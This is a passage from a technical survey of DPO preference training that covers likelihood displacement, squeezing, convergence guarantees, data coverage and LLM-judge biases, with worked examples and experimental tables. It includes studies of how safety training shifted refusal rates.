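Suppose vectors have two coordinates and the first stands for negation. "No" is (1, 1), "Never" is (1.5, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−0.5, 1), which points away from negation because "Never" is the more negative word. The hidden embedding starts at (2, 2). Each time it moves by (−0.5, 1), the score of "No" rises by 0.5 and that of "Yes" by 1.5, while the score of "Never" falls by 0.75.

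| Units moved | Probability of No | Probability of Never | Probability of Yes | DPO loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.721 | 0.265 | 0.013 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.858 | 0.026 | 0.116 | 0.576 |
| 4 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.499 | 0.474 |
| 6 | 0.119 | below 0.001 | 0.881 | 0.387 |

The loss falls with each row of the table. "No" gains at first because it takes probability from "Never". Once "Never" has almost none left, "Yes" overtakes "No" because its score rises three times as fast. Stopping early would have produced a better model.

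The example keeps the token vectors fixed, but Razin and colleagues' analysis lets them change during training. Their analysis also treats each hidden embedding as a free parameter, although in a real network the embeddings all depend on shared weights. The analysis therefore needs experimental support, particularly for longer responses.

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at every position matter. Razin and colleagues summarise their similarity in a centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If a is the sum of the hidden embeddings along the chosen response and b the sum along the rejected one, then

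CHES = a · b − a · a

Suppose a has length 5. The score is −25 if b is perpendicular to a, 0 if b equals a, and +25 if b points the same way as a but is twice as long. A higher score predicts more displacement. The score also tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer than the chosen one, because almost all hidden embeddings in current models have positive dot products with each other, so extra tokens add to a · b.

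To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback and trained models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Sets with higher scores made the log-probability of the chosen responses fall further, while the lowest-scoring set made it rise. Two simpler measures did not predict displacement: the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, and the similarity of the final hidden embeddings alone. Two responses can therefore be worded differently and still cause displacement, and the score depends on the model as well as the text.

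### Safety training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could do harm in a realistic task. They tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests, though both already refused most of them. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in a set from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. A judge model labelled each response as refusing or complying, and refusals counted as better. When both responses had the same label, a reward model determined which was better.

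After DPO on these pairs, both models refused less often.

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These figures are for the training prompts, and the drops on held-out prompts were similar. The chosen responses had lost probability. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training repeatedly lowered the probability of one refusal to favour another. Like "No" and "Never" in the one-word experiment, the two responses had much in common, and part of the lost probability went to compliant answers.

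The reward model is unlikely to be the main cause. It might have given higher scores to refusals that sounded more helpful, and so trained the models to comply, but picking the winning response at random gave similar results.

The score also identified the pairs responsible. Pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers tended to score higher than pairs with one of each, even after correcting for length. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates dropped again with larger shares. Training on a separate set of responses written by a range of models and labelled by people caused neither displacement nor a drop in refusals. The problem therefore came from the pairs as well as the loss. Both models are small, though, and all the pairs concerned unsafe requests, whereas a general chat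 dataset would also include harmless ones.

### Pushing down an unlikely token

Another explanation concerns how one training step changes next-token probabilities. Suppose a gradient step of size η acts directly on the scores and lowers the log-probability of a rejected token r. The score of r falls by η(1 − p(r)), and the score of every other token j rises by ηp(j), so the most likely of these other tokens gets the largest rise.

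The next example takes one exaggerated step with η = 4, starting from a position where the rejected token is already very unlikely.

| Token | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely token | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Second token | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Third token | 0.0999 | 0.02 |
| Rejected token | 0.0001 | 0.0000002 |

The rejected token had a probability of only 0.0001, so almost all of the 0.25 that the most likely token gained came from the second and third tokens, which were not the intended targets of training. Researchers call this the squeezing effect, following Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland's *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024). If the most likely token was a good choice, the model becomes more predictable but may lose little quality, but if it was a mistake, the model will make that mistake more often.

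DPO also pushes up the chosen response's probability. While the preceding text is the same in both responses, the upward and downward pushes combine so that the scores of other tokens don't change directly. After the responses diverge, the model predicts their tokens from different texts, and the downward push on the rejected response acts alone. One-word answers both follow the same prompt, so squeezing can't directly explain the results for "No" and "Never". Those results depend on the vectors that different tokens share.

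Ren and Sutherland's framework also describes how a training step on one text changes predictions for another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse too much, describes this change as approximately the product of three factors. The first is the direction in which the loss pushes the scores on the training example. The second is how closely the network links the two texts, meaning how much a parameter change for one also changes the scores for the other. The third converts the changed scores into probabilities. A push on the rejected response can therefore change the scores of the chosen one if the network links their contexts closely, which is broadly what the CHES score measures. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies the same framework to supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

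*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, finds that squeezing occurs when the rejected response is an easy negative, one to which the model already assigns low probability. The loss on such a pair is small, but the push on the rejected side can remain large. In the earlier worked example of DPO, for instance, the rejected response had become 66 million times less probable, but the pair's gradient weight was still 0.12, about a quarter of its initial value.

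### The three effects in 3D-Properties

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) describes the same process as three effects. First, the probability of rejected responses drops drastically. Training then degrades into suppressing rejected responses, with little influence on the chosen ones. Finally, probability disperses to responses outside the data.

Their explanation rests on the gradients of the DPO loss with respect to the two probabilities. The gradient for the rejected response divided by the gradient for the chosen one is

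−π(chosen)/π(rejected)

As the rejected response becomes less probable, this ratio grows, and Yan and colleagues conclude that the rejected response comes to dominate the gradient. But training changes probabilities through the model's parameters, and an equal change in a token's score changes a tiny probability much less than a large one. The two gradients with respect to the log-probabilities are always equal in size and opposite in sign. The formula also implies that in the worked example, where the chosen response had a log-probability of −118 and the rejected one −98, the gradient for the rejected response would be about 500 million times smaller than for the chosen one, even though most of the margin came from the rejected response.

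The same choice of scale affects their comparison with reward models. They find that the gradients for a reward model's two scores are balanced and infer that reward training doesn't have the three effects. But DPO's gradients are just as balanced when taken with respect to its implicit rewards. The two kinds of model differ because a language model's probabilities must sum to one, while rewards have no fixed total. If training lowers the probability of both responses, other responses must become more likely, but lowering both scores in a reward model doesn't raise any other response's score.

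Yan and colleagues did observe these effects in their experiments. In a toy model with four prompts and ten possible responses, chosen responses gained probability early in training and later lost it to two responses that were in no pair. They acknowledge that the toy model exaggerates what happens in a normal run, because it trained on the same data for up to 2,000 epochs.

They also trained two Baichuan2 models on mathematics problems, using either each model's own responses or outside ones. The outside chosen responses were the dataset's solutions, and the outside rejected responses came from an older model, Qwen1.5-7B. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4 gave full marks, averaged over two test sets.

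| Chosen responses | Rejected responses | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | No preference training | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Model's own | Model's own | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Outside | Model's own | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Model's own | Outside | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Outside | Outside | 26.8% | 46.6% |

The squeezing account fits the 13B results well. The model usually assigns low probability to outside rejected responses before training, and both runs that used them ended below the starting score. The account fits the 33B results poorly, because training entirely on outside responses did almost as well as training on the model's own. The sources also differ in quality and difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a response's initial probability.

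Yan and colleagues say that the lost probability disperses randomly, but the other experiments suggest more of a pattern. In the 27-sequence language, it collected on a few sequences, and in the one-word experiments, it went mostly to tokens recognisably related to the chosen word. The embedding analysis and the squeezing effect each predict which tokens should gain probability, but neither can yet predict which complete answers a chat model will favour.

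### Why some loss of probability is normal

Chosen responses can lose probability while a model improves. Suppose the chosen responses in a dataset fall into four types, equally common but of different quality, and supervised fine-tuning has taught the reference model to write each type a quarter of the time. A better model might write the best type 70% of the time and the others 10% each. The average change in the log-probability of the chosen responses is then

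0.25 × log(0.70/0.25) + 0.75 × log(0.10/0.25) = −0.43

The fall happens because the model becomes more selective. This fits the earlier finding by Rafailov and colleagues that win rates rise and then decline as chosen responses lose probability.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) also treats displacement as compatible with better answers, at least for DPO and SimPO. It attributes displacement to an implicit reward that isn't normalised over unseen responses, and finds that the fall in log-probability is concentrated on outlier tokens. If so, a response's total log-probability can be misleading. A fall of 30 could mean that each of 200 tokens lost 0.15, or that three unusual tokens lost 10 each and the rest didn't change. The second case might make little difference to most of what the model writes.

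### When displacement does harm

Displacement is probably harmless when the responses that gain probability are good substitutes for those that lose it. This is often the case in open-ended chat, where a question has many good answers. Razin and colleagues see DPO's success in general instruction-following as a sign that displacement is often benign there. Displacement is riskier when a small change in the output, such as from refusing to complying, can make a good response bad, or when both responses in a pair are of the kind developers want more of. Longer training adds to the risk because chosen responses may start to lose probability only after the rejected ones have little left.

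Safety training can also go wrong in the opposite direction from the SORRY-Bench experiment. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, fine-tuned eight open base models to follow instructions and then trained them on PKU-Safe-RLHF, a public collection of safety preferences. They compared their new loss with DPO, IPO and SafeDPO, a version of DPO that accounts for whether each response is safe.

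DPO and SafeDPO made the models much more resistant to harmful requests, but the models also refused more harmless ones and wrote worse answers on general chat benchmarks. IPO largely avoided these side effects but improved safety only slightly. In the Gemma-2 runs for which Cherednichenko and Klypa plotted likelihoods, DPO and SafeDPO also clearly lowered the probability of the preferred responses.

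The difference from Razin and colleagues' result may come from the pairs. Training lowers the probability of refusing when both responses are refusals, but lowers the probability of complying when a safe response is paired with a harmful answer. The latter effect may also extend to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Neither paper tests this explanation, and the starting models also differ, since the SORRY-Bench experiment used chat models that already refused most unsafe requests.

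*Suan* also does not show that displacement caused the extra refusals and poorer answers, since the same training could have produced all three. Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned their own method but ran the rival methods at their published default settings, which may have widened the gap.

In a further test on Llama-3.1, the quality of the DPO-trained model's answers collapsed at β = 0.01. Attack success was then a poor measure of safety, because a model that can't write useful answers can't usefully help with harmful requests. A small β alone doesn't explain the collapse, since 0.01 was the best value in Mahadik and colleagues' Qwen3 experiments, which used different data and tuned the learning rate.

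Researchers disagree about whether to discard the pairs that cause displacement. Filtering worked in the refusal experiment, where most pairs contained two responses of the same type. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that such pairs may carry useful information even when a margin-based loss handles them badly. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also argues for keeping difficult pairs. Its method, which keeps them, outperformed earlier remedies for displacement when used to train Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback. In ordinary chat data, two similar responses may differ in exactly the detail the rater cared about, so removing the pair would remove that information.

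## What convergence guarantees prove about a preference loss

Several papers prove that DPO or a closely related method converges, and some prove that it converges quickly. These proofs don't rule out judges liking the answers less as the loss falls, because "convergence" can mean several things, and theorists rarely prove what developers care about most, that the answers improve.

| Claim | How theorists usually treat it | What it depends on |
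|---|---|---|
| Training reaches a model that minimises the loss | They prove it for very simple models, or assume it | Such a model has to exist |
| Training gets there at a certain rate | They prove it for very simple models | Exact or nearly exact gradients |
| The minimiser is the intended model | They prove it under assumptions | The Bradley-Terry model, a flexible enough network and representative data |
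| A judge prefers the intended model's answers | They assume it | Agreement between the judge and the reward in the theory |

The target is usually the model that maximises reward minus a KL penalty, π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x). DPO reaches it if training makes the implicit reward match the true reward for every prompt and response. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) calls that condition unrealistic, because supervised learning can at best guarantee a small average error on responses like those in the data.

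### When no model minimises the loss

With one label per pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.0067 at a margin of 5 to 0.000045 at 10, so no finite margin minimises it. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) give the general rule in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. If a share α of people prefer one response, the expected loss is lowest when the margin equals log[α/(1 − α)], which is infinite when α is 1.

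This can matter even when people would disagree about a pair, because a pair with a single label has a recorded preference share of 100% or 0%.

A margin of 5 requires the two log-ratios to differ by 50 at β = 0.1 but only by 10 at β = 0.5. But when the best margin is infinite, the best log-ratio difference is infinite at every β, so in the limit β no longer restrains the model. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument for IPO.

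IPO's squared loss is lowest at a finite margin, even when the labels are unanimous. Averaged over raters, that margin is 2α − 1, which is never more than 1. The table compares the two losses at β = 0.1 for a pair that training can fit independently of other pairs. It shows the odds that the model writes the preferred response rather than the other one.

| Share who prefer the response | DPO: best log-ratio difference | DPO: odds multiplied by | IPO: best log-ratio difference | IPO: odds multiplied by |
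|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 58 | 2 | 7 |
| 80% | 13.9 | about 1 million | 6 | about 400 |
| 99% | 46 | about 10²⁰ | 9.8 | about 18,000 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 10 | about 22,000 |

Azar and colleagues also ran a small synthetic experiment with a fixed set of options. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), DPO was prone to overfitting in that experiment, and IPO could avoid it.

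An infinite optimum does less harm if training approaches it slowly. If plain gradient descent widens a pair's margin z at a speed proportional to the pair's weight, σ(−z), the time needed to get from 0 to z is proportional to e^z + z − 1. Reaching a margin of 10 therefore takes about 145 times as long as reaching 5. Optimisers that rescale small gradients can widen it faster. A run of a few thousand steps won't reach an infinite margin, but it may widen the margin enough to damage the model.

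In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues examined which models lie in that direction. When each response appears in only one pair, DPO's loss approaches zero as long as the probability of every rejected response falls fast enough relative to that of its chosen partner. The chosen responses don't have to gain probability, so almost all the model's probability can end up on responses outside the data. This result covers the more usual case in which DPO has no finite minimum, whereas Rafailov and colleagues' proposition about infinitely many minimisers assumed data for which it has one.

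### A finite optimum can also be far away

Contradictory labels in the right proportions would give DPO a finite optimum, but it could still be far from the reference model. If 80% of people prefer one response to another, the odds of the preferred response over the other at that optimum are 4^(1/β) times the reference model's odds. That factor is 16 at β = 0.5, about a million at β = 0.1 and about a trillion at β = 0.05.

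How much a factor of a million matters depends on the length of the response. Spread over 200 tokens, it changes each token's probability by about 7% on average. In a one-word answer, it can turn a word the model almost never wrote into one it writes half the time.

RLHF has the same optimum, so this isn't a defect specific to DPO. A distant optimum also doesn't explain why judged quality falls. As 1/β increases, the intended model's average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward across its responses, which can't be negative. Its win rate can't fall either, as long as the chance of winning a comparison rises with the reward. If training reached the intended model and the judge agreed with the reward, lowering β would therefore never lower judged quality. The declines that Rafailov and colleagues measured at small β mean that at least one of these conditions failed.

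### Rates of convergence

In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2025) study how the sampler, the rule for choosing which two responses to compare, affects how fast DPO reaches the intended model. They prove that drawing both responses uniformly from all possible ones gives "linear" convergence, while samplers they designed give "quadratic" convergence.

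The error is the difference between the true reward gap of two responses and the gap in their implicit rewards. Linear convergence means each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the error. With uniform sampling, the error after T steps is at most 0.588^T. Quadratic convergence means the new error is roughly proportional to the square of the old one. In the next table, both kinds of convergence start from an invented error of 0.5, and the last column assumes for simplicity that each step squares the error exactly.

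| Step | Linear, factor 0.588 | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.294 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.173 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.0039 |
| 4 | 0.060 | 0.000015 |

Linear convergence needs about 20 steps to match the last figure in the quadratic column.

The difference comes from the slope of the logistic function. The gradient depends on the gap between the true preference probability and the implied one. For a small error in reward, this gap is about the error times the slope, which is 0.25 when two responses have equal rewards and 0.197 when their rewards differ by 1. Under uniform sampling, no single step size can fully correct both kinds of pair. The new samplers choose pairs with unequal rewards more often, by just enough to offset the smaller slope, so one step leaves only an error of the order of the original error squared. One sampler requires the true rewards, which are unknown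 in practice, and the other uses the implicit rewards instead.

Shi, Zhou and Du prove these rates for a tabular model, which has one adjustable number for each possible response and no parameters shared between responses. They also assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, gradients are exact, and preference probabilities are known. A real language model has far more possible responses than parameters, and almost all responses drawn uniformly would be gibberish. When gradients are noisy, they prove only linear convergence for the new samplers, down to an error set by the noise, even in the tabular setting.

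Faster convergence is not evidence of a better model, because both samplers lead to the same minimiser. The faster method saves computation if the minimiser is a good model, but if judged quality peaks before training reaches the minimiser, the model passes that peak sooner. In the 2024 summarisation experiment, models with a small β peaked early, and with a faster optimiser they would have been getting worse for more of the epoch.

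Shi, Zhou and Du also adapted their sampler to language models and report an improvement of more than 7.4% over ordinary DPO on a safety dataset. This kind of theory can therefore suggest useful methods. But the adapted sampler also changes which responses receive labels, so the gain may not come from faster convergence.

### What a nearly minimal loss guarantees about pairs

Wills and colleagues connect the loss to a quantity that they call contextual preference accuracy. It is the reward accuracy one would measure on unlimited new pairs from the same source, with half credit for ties. If the expected loss is within ε of the lowest that any predictor could achieve, then

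best possible accuracy − accuracy ≤ √(2ε)

An excess loss of 0.01 thus puts the model within 14 percentage points of the best possible accuracy, and an excess of 0.0001 puts it within 1.4 points. The inequality follows from standard classification theory and holds without any assumption about the network, but it applies only to accuracy on pairs. Wills and colleagues stress that this accuracy doesn't establish that the model writes better answers. In the 2024 experiment, reward accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate for DPO, so even a perfect guarantee about accuracy would have been little help to a developer choosing which checkpoint to keep.

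DPO may also be unable to bring the excess loss close to zero. It gives every response a single score, so the difference in score between A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C. Each preference corresponds to log-odds of 0.405, so the scores imply log-odds of 0.811 for A against C, or a preference of 69%. If 90% of people actually prefer A to C, no scores fit all three figures, even though the majority preferences are consistent with the order A, B, C.

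The main result in the same paper concerns this mismatch, called triangle-curl. It is the squared amount by which the true log-odds fail to add up, averaged over random triangles of responses, and it is zero only when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. The paper proves an upper limit on the loss that triangle-curl can add and, under further conditions, a lower limit. A larger network can fit the scores better but can't remove this part of the loss.

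### Coverage

These guarantees concern only responses like those in the data. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows that even with unlimited labels, the DPO loss doesn't constrain responses that the data source never produces.

Coverage measures how well the responses in the data represent those that some model would write. One simple measure is the largest ratio of a response's probability under that model to its frequency in the data, with a higher ratio meaning worse coverage. If the intended model gives a type of answer 20% of the time and the data contain it once in 1,000 responses, the ratio for that type is 200.

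The further the optimum is from the reference model, the worse data sampled from the reference model covers it. Suppose the reference model gives a certain one-word answer once in a million times and another answer the rest of the time, and 80% of people prefer the rare one. At β = 0.1, the intended model gives the rare answer 51% of the time, about 500,000 times as often as the reference model. Only about one in 500,000 pairs sampled from the reference model would contain that answer.

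*The Importance of Online Data* gives counterexamples for both DPO and IPO in which poor data coverage leaves the KL divergence from the reference model unbounded. This happens because neither loss enforces the KL penalty outside the data.

DPO's guarantees also tend to require more data coverage. In *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025), the error bound for DPO depends on how well the data cover every model that training could produce. The bound for a version of offline RLHF with "pessimism", which marks down responses whose reward is uncertain, requires coverage only of the one model it has to match. These are upper bounds, so a worse bound for DPO doesn't prove a worse result. The usual kind of RLHF also differs from the version compared here, because it relies on a KL penalty instead of explicit pessimism.

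### Sparse data and misleading labels

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) proves that training can go wrong when some responses are rare in the data. The examples in the proof have three possible answers, true rewards between 0 and 1, and a model whose odds between any two answers never exceed 2.7 to 1, so margins can't grow without limit.

In the first construction, the best answer makes up more than half of the data and a poor answer is very rare. When the reward gap is 1, people prefer the poor answer 27% of the time, so the only comparison that includes it may record it as the winner. If it does, DPO, IPO and SimPO raise its probability. There is at least a 10% chance that the trained model's average reward is more than 0.15 below the best achievable. This holds for any dataset with more than one pair, and for DPO at any β.

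In the other construction, the starting model is already the best one, but the data rarely include the best answer. A single unlucky label can make training lower that answer's probability. The average reward then falls by more than 0.1, again with a chance of at least 10%. This can still happen even when DPO includes a supervised learning term on the chosen responses.

The 10% figure matches the 27% chance of a misleading label multiplied by the chance, about 37% or more, that an answer making up 1/N of the data appears exactly once among N samples. More data therefore fails to help only if the rare answer becomes rarer as the dataset grows. If its share stayed the same, further comparisons would eventually correct the bad label.

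As in the constructions, most responses in real preference data appear only once. But a language model shares parameters between similar responses, so the effect of one misleading label is combined with the effects of many other labels. The theorem proves that a small divergence from the reference model doesn't by itself protect against this kind of damage, but it can't be used to estimate how often chat models suffer it.

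Rashidinejad and Tian consider their result stronger than earlier ones because Azar and colleagues' argument relies on unbounded rewards, and the counterexamples in *The Importance of Online Data* involve events whose probability approaches zero. This limits how much the earlier arguments imply about a finite training run, but doesn't make them wrong.

### Fresh samples and the cost of offline data

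*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compares offline data with on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the model during training. In each round of its version of on-policy DPO, the current model generates a batch of response pairs, a rater labels them, and training fully minimises the DPO loss on that batch.

Each round moves the model closer to the intended one, so its next batch contains more of the responses that matter. Kim and colleagues prove that the error shrinks by a constant factor per round if the batches are large enough. They also prove that no method restricted to comparisons from the starting model can match this in the worst case. If ε is the remaining error in the model's parameters and C measures coverage (larger is worse), the number of labelled pairs needed grows roughly as follows.

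| Data | Pairs needed | At ε = 0.1 | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, worst case | C/ε² | 100 × C | 10,000 × C |
| On-policy | C × log(1/ε) | 2.3 × C | 4.6 × C |

The last two columns leave out constants, so only their trend is meaningful. Fresh sampling doesn't remove C, because the first batch still has to be large enough to contain useful information about the intended model. When C is in the hundreds of thousands, as in the one-word example above, both approaches would need an impractical number of labels.

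The proofs assume that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and that the intended model belongs to a class in which each response's log probability ratio is a linear function of fixed features, up to a constant for each prompt. A neural network doesn't have fixed features. Kim and colleagues also define success as closeness to the intended model. If the rater prefers long answers, on-policy DPO converges faster to a model that writes them.

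### An error bound for most offline losses

In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) try to bound how far a trained model is from a good one without relying on DPO's original derivation. Their analysis covers DPO, IPO and several related methods.

The theorem's benchmark is a model that minimises the expected loss on every possible pair at once. The theorem uses this benchmark because earlier work had shown that these losses can't in general produce a model that no other model beats in more than half of comparisons, which would be a more ambitious target. The theorem needs five assumptions.

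- All log-probabilities are bounded. None is more than R/4 from zero.
- The benchmark model exists and the network can represent it. (In the conference version, an approximate match is enough, with a slightly different condition on the loss.)
- The loss is "proper", so minimising it on a pair recovers a known function of the true preference probability. The logistic and squared losses both qualify.
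- The data cover the benchmark model. Squared errors in log-probability, averaged over the responses it would write, are at most C times as large as they are over the data.
- The loss is curved around its minimum, with a curvature of at least c.

If the expected loss is within ε of the benchmark's, the KL divergence between the benchmark and the trained model is at most

√(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (e^R/2) × (Cε/c)

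A convergence guarantee is weak where the loss is nearly flat, because a model can be far from the benchmark and still have almost the same loss. The logistic loss flattens exponentially as the margin grows, while the squared loss has the same curvature everywhere.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated R and c at the end of training for a 770-million-parameter T5 model. They took R to be the average log-ratio difference and measured curvature with respect to the margin. The next table gives the curvature converted to log-ratio units, which the theorem uses, and the resulting bound for invented values of ε = 0.001 and C = 10.

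| | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Estimated R | 73.2 | 4.7 |
| Curvature c | 0.0000066 | 0.5 |
| Upper bound on the KL divergence | about 5 × 10³⁴ | 1.3 |

The DPO bound is too large to be useful, and even the IPO figure is optimistic. The theorem requires R to be at least four times the absolute value of every log-probability. For a response with a log-probability of −120, R must be at least 480, and e^480 is about 10²⁰⁸. A sharper proof might depend only on how far the trained model and the benchmark differ, but the current theorem gives no useful guarantee for any chat model. It is more useful for comparing losses, because it shows which quantities make the error grow.

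### Two losses with the same optimum

Two losses that share an optimum may still favour very different models if training stops short of that optimum or the network can't represent it. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain this in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* using the two directions of the KL divergence.

Let π_opt be the intended model. The forward divergence, KL(π_opt ‖ π), averages over responses from π_opt, so it is large when π rarely generates responses that π_opt often generates. The reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ π_opt), averages over responses from π, so it is large when π often generates responses that π_opt rarely generates. The reward objective minimises the reverse divergence (see the derivation of π_opt). Ji and colleagues prove that a generalised form of DPO instead minimises the forward divergence.

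In the following invented example, A and C are two good answers written in different styles, and B is an incoherent mixture of them.

| Model | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended model | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Model that covers both styles | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Model that picks one style | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.23 | 0.58 |

Both divergences are zero for the intended model. If the network can represent only the other two, minimising the forward divergence selects the one that writes the incoherent answer 40% of the time, and minimising the reverse divergence selects the one that writes it 4% of the time. The second model's answers are less varied, but most judges would prefer them.

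The generalised loss compares K responses sampled from the reference model using graded scores from a reward model, whereas ordinary DPO compares two responses using one label. The generalised loss matches the forward divergence only as K goes to infinity. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) derives the same contrast for pairs, but under restrictive conditions, including a constant reference probability and a model that gives all its probability to the two responses. It also finds that RLHF and DPO may no longer share an optimum when the set of available models is limited.

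Ji and colleagues tested a loss based on the reverse divergence, EXO, on Reddit summaries with Pythia 2.8B. The table gives GPT-4 win rates.

| Training signal | Method | Against the fine-tuned model | Against the chosen summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | DPO | 57.0% | 30.5% |
| Preference pairs | EXO | 83.0% | 55.0% |
| Reward model | Generalised DPO | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Reward model | EXO | 88.5% | 64.0% |
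| Reward model | PPO | 77.0% | 52.0% |

The direction of the KL divergence may not account for the whole difference between EXO and DPO. For preference pairs, EXO replaces each label of 100% with a slightly lower figure to avoid infinite values, which gives it a finite best margin (4.6 if the figure is 99%), while DPO has none. The reward-model comparison isolates the effect of direction better, since both methods use graded scores there. In a separate task, generating positive film reviews, generalised DPO improved when K rose to 4 but got worse at 8, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the forward divergence.

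When a network is limited in what it can express, either RLHF or DPO can produce the better model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs one problem in which RLHF ends with a higher true reward than DPO and another in which DPO ends higher. In the first, the reward model can express scores that the language model can't, and DPO ends up giving every answer equal probability. A proof that two methods share an ideal optimum therefore doesn't show which one works better in practice.

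### What the guarantees are good for

Theory can rule out a loss before anyone trains a model with it. Azar and colleagues' objection to DPO does not depend on experiments, and the error bound gives another reason to expect problems when margins are large. Agarwal and colleagues tested this expectation by training T5 on Reddit summaries and having Gemini 1.0 Ultra compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's.

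With the logistic loss, the win rate peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. With the squared loss, it peaked after a similar number of steps and stayed fairly stable. Both losses lowered the probability of chosen and rejected responses, but the logistic loss did so much more steeply. The researchers tried three values of β for each loss, and the logistic loss did best at 0.1, the smallest. The squared loss did about equally well at all three, so the larger β in the reported IPO run probably doesn't explain its stability.

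Removing the reference model from the squared loss made the results slightly but consistently worse, as the theory had suggested. The experiment used one small model and one task, and IPO over-optimised in some of the Pythia runs, so a finite target helps but does not guarantee that a model will avoid over-optimisation.

When coverage is good and the bound is small, a convergence result also limits how far the trained model's win rate can fall below the intended model's. By Pinsker's inequality, the win rates of two models against the same competitor can differ by at most √(KL/2), whoever the judge is. A KL divergence of 0.02 between the intended model and the trained one would put their win rates within 10 percentage points of each other. Developers would still have to measure how good the intended model is.

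The proofs also help developers work out what to change. More labels reduce statistical error, and a larger network reduces the error from limited capacity. Neither helps when people's preferences don't fit a single scale, or when the data leave out the kinds of answer the trained model will write.

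## How much of the gap comes from the judge

Most of the declines described so far are falls in scores from a language model or a reward model. The answers may have got worse, or they may only have moved away from what that judge favours. The second explanation is plausible because LLM judges have strong biases. But the most closely studied bias, towards longer answers, is mostly evidence against that explanation. If answers keep getting longer during training, this bias will tend to raise their scores and hide a decline.

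### How a judge compares two answers

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical procedure. The model under test and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer the same 805 instructions. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, reads each pair and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

Judges can favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. If a judge picked the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a model whose answers always came first would win 60% of these comparisons instead of 50%. AlpacaEval puts the answers in random order, which brings the average back to 50%. Arena-Hard has the judge compare every pair twice, once in each order, so its 500 prompts produce 1,000 judgements per model.

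Position bias is the easiest to remove, because swapping the order of two answers doesn't change what they say. Length and style biases are harder to remove, because length and style are part of the answers and sometimes part of what makes an answer good.

### What judges reward

In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues asked judges to score answers overall and on correctness, completeness, safety, style and conciseness. They then measured how closely each of the five ratings followed the overall score across a set of models. The figures are averages for four judges, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

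| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

These correlations don't prove that style determines the verdict. The judge produced the ratings and the verdict together, so a good overall impression may have raised the style rating.

In a second experiment, which tests cause and effect more directly, Feuer and colleagues took the answers of an 8-billion-parameter model tuned with DPO, altered them all in the same way, and had a judge score them again.

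| Change to every answer | Fall in the Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording, without synonyms or unusual words | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic and irritating tone | 96% |

A model that scored 40 with its original answers would score about 35 with a factual error added to each, and less than 2 with a sarcastic tone. The changes aren't equally large, since one altered fact leaves most of an answer intact while a change of tone affects every sentence. People would also mark down a rude assistant. Feuer and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge here to save money, and a stronger model might catch more of the errors.

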